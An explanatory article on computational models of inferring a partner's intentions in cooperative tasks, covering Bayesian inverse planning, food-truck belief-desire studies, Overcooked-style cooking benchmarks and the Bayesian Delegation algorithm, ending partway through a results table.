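# Computational models of inferring partner intentions in human-AI cooperation

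## What does it mean to infer a partner's intention?

Inferring a partner's intention means working out what they are trying to achieve from what they visibly do. People who share a task do this constantly and mostly without effort. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have built computer models of this ability since the 1970s, some to explain how people do it and others to make machines that can work with people. Many recent tests use simple cooking games. In *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) presented a model called Bayesian Delegation. It lets programs that cannot talk to each other divide up kitchen work.

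Two cooks are making a salad in silence. They have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on one plate and deliver it. When one cook walks towards the tomatoes, the other has to guess what the first is doing in order to decide whether to start on the lettuce, fetch a plate or help with the tomato. In an open kitchen, starting on the lettuce looks sensible, since two people chopping in parallel finish sooner. But if a counter splits the room so that only one cook can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife, neither can chop a tomato alone, and the second cook should help.

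### Actions, goals and intentions

Suppose two cooks are making a salad together, and one walks towards the tomatoes. The other cook can see this action but has to infer the intention behind it, which is what the first cook is currently trying to bring about. In most of the models, an intention is either a goal or a sub-task. The goal is the state in which the job should end, here a delivered salad, and a sub-task is one part of the job, such as chopping the tomato. Both cooks already know the goal, so the second cook only has to infer the sub-task.

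This use of "intention" is narrower than the ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intending to do something later, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing a thing intentionally. The kitchen models deal mainly with the further intention behind a visible act. An intention also differs from a desire. Malle and Knobe (2001) describe an intention as the decision a person reaches after weighing desires, one step away from action. A hungry cook may want to eat the tomato and still intend to chop it for the salad.

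An action can also be intentional when it fails. In *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013) give the example of a person who reaches for a cup of coffee and spills it. They count the reaching as intentional because it had a purpose. They exclude movements made for their own sake, such as dancing, and aims of keeping something constant, such as following a person at a fixed distance. Sub-tasks in a cooking game fit this restricted notion well because each has a definite end state, such as a chopped tomato.

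Inferring an intention is difficult because one action usually fits several. The cook heading for the tomatoes may be going to chop one, pass one across the counter, or get the plates behind them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, mention a chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé. Wu and colleagues showed people a scene in which one agent moves to put a tomato down on the counter, which could be a step towards plating the tomato or chopping the lettuce. A few moves later the plating explanation becomes more probable, but a partner who waits for those moves loses time.

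The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates shared intention with an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing in the same park make the same movements. Only the dancers are doing something together, but a record of everyone's movements would not show the difference. Searle concluded that each dancer has a "we-intention" that nothing simpler can explain. Michael Bratman instead explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. Each person intends that *we* do the thing and that their plans for doing it mesh. If two people both intend to paint the house, but one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share an intention to paint it.

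The salad has the same problem on a small scale. Once both vegetables are chopped, the cooks can combine them before plating, or plate either the lettuce or the tomato first. If each cook follows a different order, they may end up facing each other with full hands. Bratman (2022) argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that the capacity to plan one's own activities over time, with some additions, is enough for acting together. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an AI teammate from a planner. But two programs can have plans that mesh without having anything Searle would accept as a shared intention, so good teamwork in a game does not settle the philosophical dispute.

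### The working vocabulary

A model represents the cooks' work in the kitchen as a sequence of decisions. The *state* is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, including where every cook and object is and whether the tomato is whole or chopped. An *action* is what a cook can do in one time step, such as moving one square or staying put. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to what happens, with penalties as negative rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

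The *value of an action*, or Q-value, is the total reward a cook can expect after taking that action now and acting well from then on. When an action has a certain outcome, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′)

where s is the present state, a the action, R the immediate reward, s′ the next state and V(s′) the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

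Suppose each time step costs 1, nothing is discounted, and the tomato is four steps to the east. For a cook who wants the tomato, a step east has a value of −4, standing still has a value of −5 because all four steps remain, and a step west has a value of −6. If the lettuce is to the west, a step east is a good move for a cook who wants the tomato and a poor one for a cook who wants the lettuce, so seeing it is evidence that the cook wants the tomato. But if the plates are three squares beyond the tomato on the same path, a step east is the best move toward both the tomato and the plates, by the same margin, so seeing it doesn't help an observer tell which of the two the cook wants.

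With two cooks, the next state also depends on what the partner does. A cook therefore can't work out the value of an action without some assumption about what the partner intends to do.

In these models, a probability is an observer's degree of belief about the partner's intention. An observer might assign "chop the tomato" a probability of 0.7 even if the walking cook has already decided to do it. Most of the models compute these probabilities by inverse planning, which means calculating how likely a planner with each intention would be to act as the partner did.

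*Theory of mind* is the broader ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) traces the term to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on chimpanzees. Psychologists later tested the ability with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sally leaves a marble in a box, Anne moves it to a basket while Sally is out, and the child has to predict where Sally will look. Inferring an intention is only part of theory of mind, since it can be done without attributing beliefs. In a game where both cooks can see the whole kitchen, inferring intentions alone is usually enough, because neither cook can be wrong about where the tomato is.

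### Watching and taking part

An observer who thinks the odds are 60 to 40 can just report them, but a partner has to act at every time step, even if only by standing still. The partner's action also changes what the other cook will do next. So a model may agree closely with human onlookers and still be a clumsy teammate, since hesitation doesn't count against an onlooker. Wu and colleagues tested their model in both roles.

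*Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026), illustrates the partner's role with an example about breakfast. Alice is having either coffee, for which she uses a mug, or juice, for which she uses a glass. A robot that sees her take a mug can infer that she is having coffee and start grinding the beans. The tutorial groups Bayesian Delegation with work that uses recognition to improve teamwork, separately from work on recognition itself.

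Inferring an intention also depends on whether the actor knows they are being observed. In "keyhole" recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or indifferent to them. In "intended" recognition, the actor deliberately makes their purpose easy to read, as a cook might by holding up a tomato before walking off with it. An opponent may instead hide their purpose. Teammates have good reason to make their intentions clear, but a model that treats every action as keyhole behaviour will miss deliberate signals like the cook's.

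### Where the idea came from

AI researchers first studied this problem as plan recognition. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) defined the task as inferring an actor's goal from a series of actions and organizing those actions into a plan that leads to the goal. The system it described, BELIEVER, was meant as a psychological theory of how human observers understand a single actor.

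Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, expressed the reasoning in logic. One of his examples has a library of four plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. If the library is complete, someone who gets a gun is going hunting or robbing a bank. If the same person then goes to a bank, they are there to rob it or cash a cheque. Hunting and cashing a cheque would together explain both actions, but Kautz's rule prefers the smallest number of separate plans, so it concludes that the person is robbing the bank. The method finds only plans that someone has written into the library. It also cannot express that hunting trips are more common than bank robberies. Kautz acknowledges that the probabilistic approach has the advantage of representing such differences in likelihood.

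Probabilistic versions followed in the 1990s. Baker objects that they took the probability of each action, given a goal, from the designer or from recordings of past behaviour. Because these models did no planning, they had little basis for inferring goals in a new situation. Mirsky and colleagues credit Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner with adding a planner in 2009. The 2009 method compares the cost of reaching a goal through the observed actions with the cost of reaching it without them.

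Terminology in this field is inconsistent. The tutorial's advice on the term "intent recognition" is "Don't use this term. Nothing good comes from it." Goal recognition produces a label for the actor's goal, plan recognition produces a structure of the steps the actor has taken and will take, and activity recognition produces a label for a stretch of noisy sensor data. By these definitions, most of the cooking models do goal recognition, with sub-tasks as the goals.

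Psychologists have studied what people assume when they watch someone act. They concluded that observers expect an actor to pursue a goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. Infants seem to expect this too. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed animated shapes to babies of six to twelve months, who expected a shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal even after its surroundings changed. Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to pull a toy dumbbell apart. When given the toy, these children pulled it apart about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed.

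Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned the efficiency assumption into a model that makes numerical predictions, and compared these with people's judgements of figures moving through mazes. Baker stresses that the assumption requires only that observers tend to see people as rational, not that people really are.

### Two kitchens that are easy to confuse

Cooking suits this research because a recipe breaks into sub-tasks, only some of which have a fixed order, and people in a cramped kitchen get in each other's way. The video game *Overcooked* inspired two environments with easily confused names. Wu and colleagues built gym-cooking for Bayesian Delegation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the benchmark now known as Overcooked-AI in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*.

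| | gym-cooking (Wu and colleagues) | Overcooked-AI (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finish one tomato or salad recipe | Deliver as many onion soups as possible |
| Possible actions | Move in four directions or stay | The same, plus "interact" |
| Settings | Three recipes in each of three kitchens | Five kitchens, one recipe |
| End of a game | Delivery, or 100 time steps | 400 time steps in the main tests |
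| Main score | Time steps used; fewer is better | 20 points a soup; more is better |

Scores from gym-cooking and Overcooked-AI cannot be compared, because the first counts time steps and the second counts points. Pairs of Bayesian Delegation agents needed about 35 time steps on average in gym-cooking, which is a good result. A score of 35 in Overcooked-AI would be less than the points for two soups.

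Even studies in the Overcooked-AI family set different tasks, so they need to be compared with care. Players make tomato soup in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021). *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) gives 1 point per dish over 1,000 time steps, while players in *NestRL* (2026) make one of several recipes as quickly as possible.

### Playing with copies and playing with strangers

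Self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In those games, a weak move by the opponent only helps the agent, but Carroll and colleagues point out that in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In their small example, an agent expects a reward of 8 because it assumes its partner will act sensibly, but the partner makes the other choice and both get 1.

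Copies of an agent that are trained together can also develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained this way learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable, which a human partner would be unlikely to guess.

In zero-shot coordination, an agent cooperates with a partner it never met in training and has no prior agreement with. Hu and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that have since studied it in Overcooked. The usual simple test is cross-play, in which researchers train several agents separately by the same method and then pair them up.

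A poor cross-play score does not always mean that the partners misread each other. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents by self-play in the Overcooked-AI kitchen called Counter Circuit. The agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another. When the researchers started training games from a wider range of situations, still using only self-play, the cross-play average rose to 140, so much of the failure had come from agents reaching unfamiliar positions. Unfamiliarity did not fully explain poor cross-play, since a gap of 71 points remained in another kitchen, Coordination Ring. The findings still led the researchers to judge the original game unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Their replacement hides some information, such as the current recipe, so that an agent may have to learn it from what its partner does.

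That harder version remained unsolved for about a year and a half. In November 2026, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had language models write the players as computer programs and improve them through self-play alone. In one kitchen that requires partners to form a convention during the game, agents from ordinary self-play training averaged 145 points with their copies and −81 with each other. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 and 172, respectively. All the partners in these pairings came from the same method, though, and Chirra and colleagues consider this kind of success necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with strangers, including humans.

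## How does a Bayesian model get from actions to intentions?

Inverse planning uses a model of planning to infer, from a partner's actions, the intention that would best explain them. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard model of theory of mind. Bayesian Delegation applies it to cooking tasks.

### The calculation

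The modeller first lists the intentions the partner might have, such as "chop the tomato" and "chop the lettuce". Each intention gets a prior, its probability before the partner acts. A planner then computes the Q-value of every available action under each intention.

Q-values say how good an action is, but the observer needs to know how likely it is. The softmax rule converts one into the other:

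P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here g is the intention for which the planner computed the Q-values, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each exp(βQ) by the total for all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better actions get higher probabilities, but even poor ones stay above zero. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the partner favours the better actions.

Once the partner acts, Bayes' rule updates the belief in each intention:

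P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, g) × P(g)

For each possible intention, the posterior probability is proportional to the prior probability multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action given that intention. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the rule with grey clouds on a summer's day. Rain has the highest posterior because it is fairly common and explains the clouds well. Sunshine is common but explains them badly, and a forest fire explains them well but is rare. When the partner acts again, the model uses the posterior over intentions as its new prior and repeats the calculation.

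### Two steps in a kitchen

Suppose a tomato is four steps to a cook's left and a lettuce is four steps to the right. Each step has a reward of −1. If the cook wants the tomato, a step left has a value of −4 and a step right has a value of −6. If the cook wants the lettuce, the values are reversed. The observer starts by assigning each goal a probability of 0.5.

Wu and colleagues set β to 1.3 in Bayesian Delegation, which makes exp(βQ) about 13 times as large for the better step as for the worse one. A cook who wants the tomato therefore steps left with probability 0.93, and a cook who wants the lettuce steps left with probability 0.07. Since the priors are equal, one step left raises the belief in "tomato" to 0.93. If β is 0.3, the two probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, and the belief rises only to 0.65.

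After the first step, the tomato is three steps away and the lettuce five. All the Q-values have changed, but the better step's value is still 2 higher than the worse step's, so a second step left is as strong evidence as the first. It raises the belief to 0.99 with β at 1.3, and to 0.77 with β at 0.3. If the cook instead steps back to the right, the evidence from the two steps cancels out and the belief returns to 0.5 for any β.

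The prior can outweigh the evidence from a single step. Suppose the observer had good reason to expect the lettuce and gave "tomato" a prior of only 0.1. One step left would then raise the probability of "tomato" to 0.60 with β at 1.3, but only to 0.17 with β at 0.3.

### What β means

As β approaches zero, Wu and colleagues explain, the observer treats the partner as acting at random. Every action is then equally likely under every intention, and watching teaches the observer nothing. As β grows towards infinity, the observer expects the partner to choose the best action every time. (The 2021 journal version of their paper misprints the first limit as infinity too. The 2020 preprint has it right.)

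If the model assumed that people act perfectly rationally, a single step right would permanently rule out the tomato. A step each way would rule out both vegetables, leaving Bayes' rule with no possible goal to update. The softmax rule avoids this by giving mistakes some probability. However, people's mistakes are not always random, which causes a separate problem.

The meaning of a β value depends on the scale of the costs, so values from studies with different costs are hard to compare. If each step cost 10 instead of 1, a β of 0.13 would give the same beliefs as 1.3 does above. The notation also varies. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, put a minus sign in front of βQ because their Q is the cost of finishing the task, so lower is better. They also call β a temperature, although a higher β makes the partner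 less random.

### When the partner changes course

The return to 0.5 is correct if the cook has had one target all along. But a cook who turns round may have changed their mind, and the calculation above doesn't allow for that. Suppose that after each step there is a one-in-four chance that the cook picks a target afresh, with tomato and lettuce equally likely. With β at 1.3, a step left and a step back would then lower the belief in "tomato" to 0.26, making lettuce the better guess.

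In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by comparing four versions of the model. The simplest assumed one fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed a sub-goal on the way to the final one. The last used only the most recent step, as a rule of thumb might.

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short films of "aliens", drawn as dots, moving through a maze towards one of three targets, A, B or C. Each film paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each target was to be the alien's goal. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap. When the wall was solid and the dot went round it, people rated A and B about equally. When there was a gap and the dot still went round, they thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning reproduces this judgement because the probability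 it assigns to an action depends on what else the partner could have done.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longer path first and then judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths to a target and judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's average answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together.

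| Task | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Sub-goal allowed | Latest step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current target | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier target | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best version in the first task, since most paths pointed clearly at one target. The difference came from a few films in which the latest steps fit A and B equally well, but the dot had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap. People remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb gave them nearly equal probabilities. This is good evidence that people combine information from the whole path, but it rests on a minority of the films.

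In the third task, some dots detoured through the same spot from several starting points, and people concluded that the dots meant to visit it. A model with one fixed goal kept predicting the direct route. A model with changing goals attributed the detour to a random change of goal and predicted more such changes.

The best version therefore depended on the task, so a modeller could choose the one that best matched people's ratings after seeing them. To check for this, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each version explained the dots' movements without using people's ratings, and the same versions did best. They suggest that people, too, choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen. This is plausible, but the researchers had designed the paths in the third task to suggest sub-goals, so the check is worth repeating on behaviour that nobody designed.

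### Partners who see only part of the scene

In the mazes, as in the open kitchen, the observer can assume that the actor knows where everything is. Without that assumption, one action can have many more explanations. A cook who opens an empty cupboard may want plates and wrongly believe that they are inside. The observer then has to infer what the partner wants and believes together, because any conclusion about one depends on what the observer assumes about the other.

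In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied this with a scenario about a hungry student and three food trucks. The trucks, which sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, sometimes come to a campus with only two parking spots. The student leaves the office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

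Most people infer that the student wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck. Walking on suggests that the student hoped to find something better, and turning back shows that the Lebanese truck was not it. People also infer that the student wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck there.

The model follows the same reasoning through four probabilities:

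Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last term is the prior over the student's initial beliefs B₀, desires D and the situation S, which includes where the trucks are. The term before it gives the probability of what the student sees, P, in that situation, which depends on the line of sight. The next term to the left describes how the initial beliefs change into new ones, B₁, after the student has looked. The term just after the ∝ sign is the softmax rule, which gives the probability of action A for someone with those beliefs and desires. On the left of the sign, B stands for the initial and new beliefs together. For a whole walk, the model repeats the calculation at every step.

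In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far spot. The analysis covered 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 participants knew that the student preferred Afghan food, then Burmese, then Colombian, but they could not see the carts and had to work out where each one was. The Afghan and Burmese carts might also be closed. In one scenario, the student sees what is to the north, goes to look in the west and returns to the north to eat. People and the model both strongly favoured the most likely explanation, that the Burmese cart is in the north and the Afghan cart is in the west but closed.

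Baker and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. One variant, TrueBelief, assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are. Another, NoCost, assumes that walking takes no effort. The researchers compared both with MotionHeuristic, which does not represent beliefs or desires and predicts people's ratings directly from the student's movements.

| Correlation with people's ratings | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
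|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief cannot explain why a student would look behind the building and come back. It assumes the student already knew what was there, so it can only treat the walk as a mistake. NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort, so passing the Korean truck is only weak evidence of how much the student hoped to find something better. Both variants lose accuracy about desires as well as beliefs, which supports the claim that people infer the two together.

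In 2011, Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum presented an earlier version of the food-truck model, along with a variant in which the student starts with a belief but never revises it. This variant can explain why someone walks steadily towards one truck, but it has to assume a very odd initial belief to explain why someone turns back. Its correlations with people's ratings were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full 2011 model.

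The results are strong, with some qualifications. MotionHeuristic matched the full model on initial beliefs in the 2017 study, although it needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second. The full model predicted people's ratings of desire well because it distinguished seven broad types of story. Within a type, where only details of the layout differed, its predictions had almost no relation to differences in those ratings. The 2017 analysis also left out five scenarios in which no combination of beliefs and desires could make the student's route efficient. The 2011 analysis had included such cases, and they accounted for most of the model's largest errors.

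A partner can use the same inference to decide whether to keep watching. In Ying and colleagues' treasure hunt, players need an amulet to get past a barrier. Only one of several wizards has it, and another character knows which one. At each turn, the player can either watch that character take a step or take a step alone. The model jointly infers the character's goal and belief, simulates what the character would do next under each explanation, and estimates how much searching the player would save by watching. It recommends watching only while the expected saving outweighs the turns spent watching. Across four experiments, its predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with how long they did.

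An earlier version of the game shows that the amount of evidence needed depends on the alternatives. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave players the same map with different numbers of wizards. On one map, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps, but they watched for 7 when it had two more wizards, because the character's first turn no longer settled which wizard had the amulet. Overall, people watched slightly longer than the model did. The researchers suggest people may have wanted to be sure the character's last step was not a mistake.

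### What the modeller has to supply

Inverse planning can manage without recordings of past behaviour only because the modeller supplies a good deal of knowledge in advance.

The list of candidate intentions matters most. Posterior probabilities add up to 1 over whatever is on the list, even if the true intention is missing. If the cook is heading for plates stored beyond the tomatoes and the list contains only "tomato" and "lettuce", the belief in "tomato" will still climb to 0.99. In gym-cooking, a search through the recipe generates the list of sub-tasks, which works because everyone in the kitchen is following the recipe. Longer lists also take more computation to check. The 2011 food-truck model allowed seven levels of liking for each of three trucks, which makes 343 possible sets of desires before counting the student's possible beliefs.

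The world model specifies each action's effects and cost. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their maze models the costs and rules of movement in advance, while participants had to rely on common sense. They argue that people bring such assumptions to any scene, but call for experiments to test this. Small differences in cost can matter. Wu and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every time step and a further 0.1 to moving, so a cook with nothing useful to do should stand still rather than move aimlessly.

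Outside games, even the available actions are hard to list. Chen and colleagues give the example of two people taking bites from the same burrito. This suggests that they are close, but it is much weaker evidence of closeness if the food truck had only one burrito left. The researchers used a language model to propose what else the pair might have done and to score each option for effort, personal contact and how well it satisfied the pair's desire. An inverse-planning model then used the scores to infer the pair's desires or relationship. In six experiments with 1,554 people, this model captured the participants' inferences. The researchers still had to write the formula that combines the scores, including the assumption that closeness makes contact less uncomfortable.

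The planner has to produce Q-values for every intention, and exact planning usually takes too much computation when the partner sees only part of the scene. The 2017 food-truck study used approximate planners for both experiments. Ying and colleagues keep a limited sample of possible goals and beliefs, and calculate the posteriors before the game begins. These approximations are reasonable, but errors in the planner lead to errors in the inferred intentions. If the planner overlooks a short route to the lettuce, a cook who takes it will seem to want something else.

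Critics of Bayesian models often object to the prior, since a modeller who can choose it freely can fit many patterns of answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says researchers can respond by measuring how common things are in the real world, treating the prior as a hypothesis and testing it in new experiments, or having the model learn it from data. The 2017 food-truck study avoided most of the problem by using nearly uniform priors over beliefs and desires. Wu and colleagues instead give a higher prior to work that the cooks can finish sooner.

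Researchers usually choose β by finding the value that best matches people's judgements. This value was 2.5 for the 2017 study's first experiment and 1.5 for its second, and Wu and colleagues chose 1.3 in a similar way. The best value also depends on which goals the model allows. For the same participants, films and ratings in the first maze experiment, the version with one fixed goal fitted best with β at 0.5, and the version with changing goals fitted best at 2.0. The fixed-goal version could account for a dot's change of direction only as noise. A low β may therefore mean that people expected an erratic partner, or that the modeller left out the intention people had in mind.

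## How can partners divide work without talking?

Two cooks who cannot talk have to choose their sub-tasks at the same time. If each expects the other to take the tomato, nobody chops it. To avoid this, each agent in Bayesian Delegation keeps a probability for every way of assigning all the team members to sub-tasks, updates these probabilities as the game goes on, and does its sub-task from the most probable assignment.

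Wu and colleagues wanted agents that could split the work when that is faster, work together on one sub-task when that is faster or necessary, and keep out of each other's way throughout.

### From a recipe to a set of allocations

The algorithm starts from a recipe written in STRIPS, a formal language for planning problems. Every sub-task has the form Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. Chopping a tomato merges it with a knife station, plating merges the chopped tomato with a plate, and delivering merges the full plate with the delivery square. Each sub-task has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and postconditions, which must hold for it to be finished. The algorithm searches through the possible steps to find all the shortest routes from the raw ingredients to the finished dish, then lists the sub-tasks on those routes.

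The list is only partly ordered, so the cooks can chop either vegetable first and then put the salad together in any of the three orders described earlier. Merge also does not specify who does the work or where the objects meet. For example, a tomato and a plate can be combined on any free counter.

A task allocation settles who does what. With two cooks, A and B, and two available sub-tasks, there are four:

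| Cook A | Cook B | Belief at the start | Belief after one step each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop tomato | Chop lettuce | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Chop lettuce | Chop tomato | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Chop tomato | Chop tomato | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Chop lettuce | Chop lettuce | 0.25 | 0.06 |

In the last two rows, the cooks share a sub-task. These rows matter a great deal in a divided kitchen, where neither cook can chop anything alone. The number of allocations grows quickly, and three cooks with three sub-tasks already have 27.

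### Prior, update and choice

The table starts from equal probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple, but Bayesian Delegation does not. It gives a prior of zero to any allocation that includes a sub-task whose preconditions are not yet met. The others get

P(ta) ∝ Σ 1/V_T(s)

where ta is the allocation and the sum runs over its sub-tasks. V_T(s) here is the estimated cost of finishing sub-task T from the present state, so quick sub-tasks get more weight. If A would need 5 steps for the tomato and B would need 5 for the lettuce, that allocation has a weight of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. If swapping jobs would take them 10 steps each, the swap has a weight of 0.2 and is half as probable.

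This rule of thumb rewards getting something done soon, so it doesn't always favour the fastest plan. For example, an allocation with one 2-step job and one 20-step job has a weight of 0.55, which is higher than the weight of an allocation with two 5-step jobs, although the second allocation would finish both jobs much sooner.

After each time step, the agent updates the allocations using the actions of every team member, including its own:

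P(ta | H) ∝ P(ta) × ∏ P(aₜ | sₜ, ta)

P(aₜ | sₜ, ta) ∝ ∏ exp(βQ_Tᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ))

H is the history of states and actions. The first product runs over time steps and the second over agents. Tᵢ is the sub-task that the allocation gives to agent i, and aᵢ is the action agent i took. The second line applies the softmax rule again to each cook and multiplies the results.

The last column of the table shows one such update, after cook A has stepped towards the tomato and cook B towards the lettuce. As in the earlier example, with β at 1.3 each step has a probability of 0.93 if the cook wants that vegetable and 0.07 if not. This ignores any effect the cooks have on each other's routes. Both steps fit the first allocation, one step fits each of the shared allocations, and neither fits the swap.

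The agent then acts on the most probable allocation without weighing the alternatives, so it commits as fully to an allocation with a probability of 0.40 as to one with 0.87. It chooses again at every time step, which limits the damage from a wrong guess in a short game.

Whenever someone finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible, the algorithm discards its beliefs and computes a new prior. So if one cook has done all the chopping so far, the model doesn't assign a higher probability to that cook chopping next.

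### Why an agent ignores what it knows about itself

Each agent knows which sub-task it has just been working on, but Bayesian Delegation leaves this knowledge out of the belief update and uses only what an outside observer could see. This looks wasteful, because the agent's own intention is the only one it could be sure of.

This approach helps agents pick the same allocation, which Wu and colleagues point out makes coordination easy. Suppose both cooks set off for the tomato. If both work from the public record, they reach nearly the same probabilities and usually the same top choice. Each can also revise its own job, and so leave the tomato to the other. If each instead held its own intention fixed, it could revise only its view of the other, and the two could end up with different beliefs about who is doing what.

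The agents' beliefs still differ slightly because each agent estimates its Q-values separately and the planner is partly random. In the 2020 preprint by Wu and colleagues, two agents make a salad in a kitchen with a narrow gap between its halves. For the first seven time steps, the only available sub-tasks are chopping the lettuce and chopping the tomato. Both agents are unsure at first who should chop the lettuce, but they come to rank the possibilities in the same order. Later, both drop the plan to plate the lettuce first and settle on plating the tomato and adding the lettuce to it.

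The outside view also makes the model's beliefs directly comparable with those of human onlookers, which Wu and colleagues used in a separate experiment.

### Two ways to plan

A planner has to turn an allocation of tasks into moves. Wu and colleagues used *bounded real-time dynamic programming*, which keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of how long it will take to finish from each state and narrows the gap by simulating possible runs. The optimistic estimate starts as the distance between the objects, ignoring barriers. The pessimistic one starts as the length of the walking routes, ignoring any time saved by passing things over a counter. Planning stops when the two estimates meet, or after 100 simulated runs of up to 75 steps each.

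If the chosen allocation gives the cooks different sub-tasks, the agent plans a *best response*. It first works out how its partner would carry out the partner's sub-task if everyone else stood still. It then treats those predicted movements as part of the kitchen:

T′(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) × π⁰(aⱼ | s)

T gives the probability of each next state s′ when both cooks act, and π⁰ is the predicted policy of partner j. Summing over the partner's possible actions leaves a single-agent problem that the ordinary planner can solve for agent i. If the partner is about to walk through the gap, the agent will go another way or wait. The prediction is shallow because it assumes the partner ignores the agent.

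If the allocation gives both cooks the same sub-task, the agent uses *joint planning*. It plans as if a single controller moved both cooks, finds the best plan for the pair and carries out its own half. Each cook has five possible actions, so the controller chooses among 25 combinations at each step. In a kitchen with a full divider, the best joint plan has the cook on the tomato side put the tomato on the divider and the cook on the knife side pick it up, although nobody programmed the agents to pass food this way. Each agent computes the joint plan separately, so the two versions may not match.

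### How well the teams did

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm with three recipes in three kitchens. The recipes were a plated tomato, a tomato and a lettuce on separate plates, and a salad with both on one plate. The kitchens differed only in their counters, which let cooks move freely in the first, made them use a narrow gap in the second and kept each cook in their own half in the third. Each team played each of the nine combinations with 20 random seeds, under the usual limit of 100 time steps.

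Each of the four comparison agents lacked part of the full model. "Fixed Beliefs" used the same prior as the full model but never updated it in response to its partner's actions. "Uniform Priors" updated its beliefs but started with all possible allocations equally likely. "Divide and Conquer" ruled out shared sub-tasks. "Greedy" took whatever sub-task it could finish soonest and ignored its partner's work. In the table, all members of a team use the same method. A shuffle is a move that undoes the previous one, such as stepping right after stepping left.

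| | Steps, two agents | Sub-tasks finished | Shuffles | Steps, three agents | Sub-tasks finished | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 | 92% | 1.6 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 | 91% | 5.0 |
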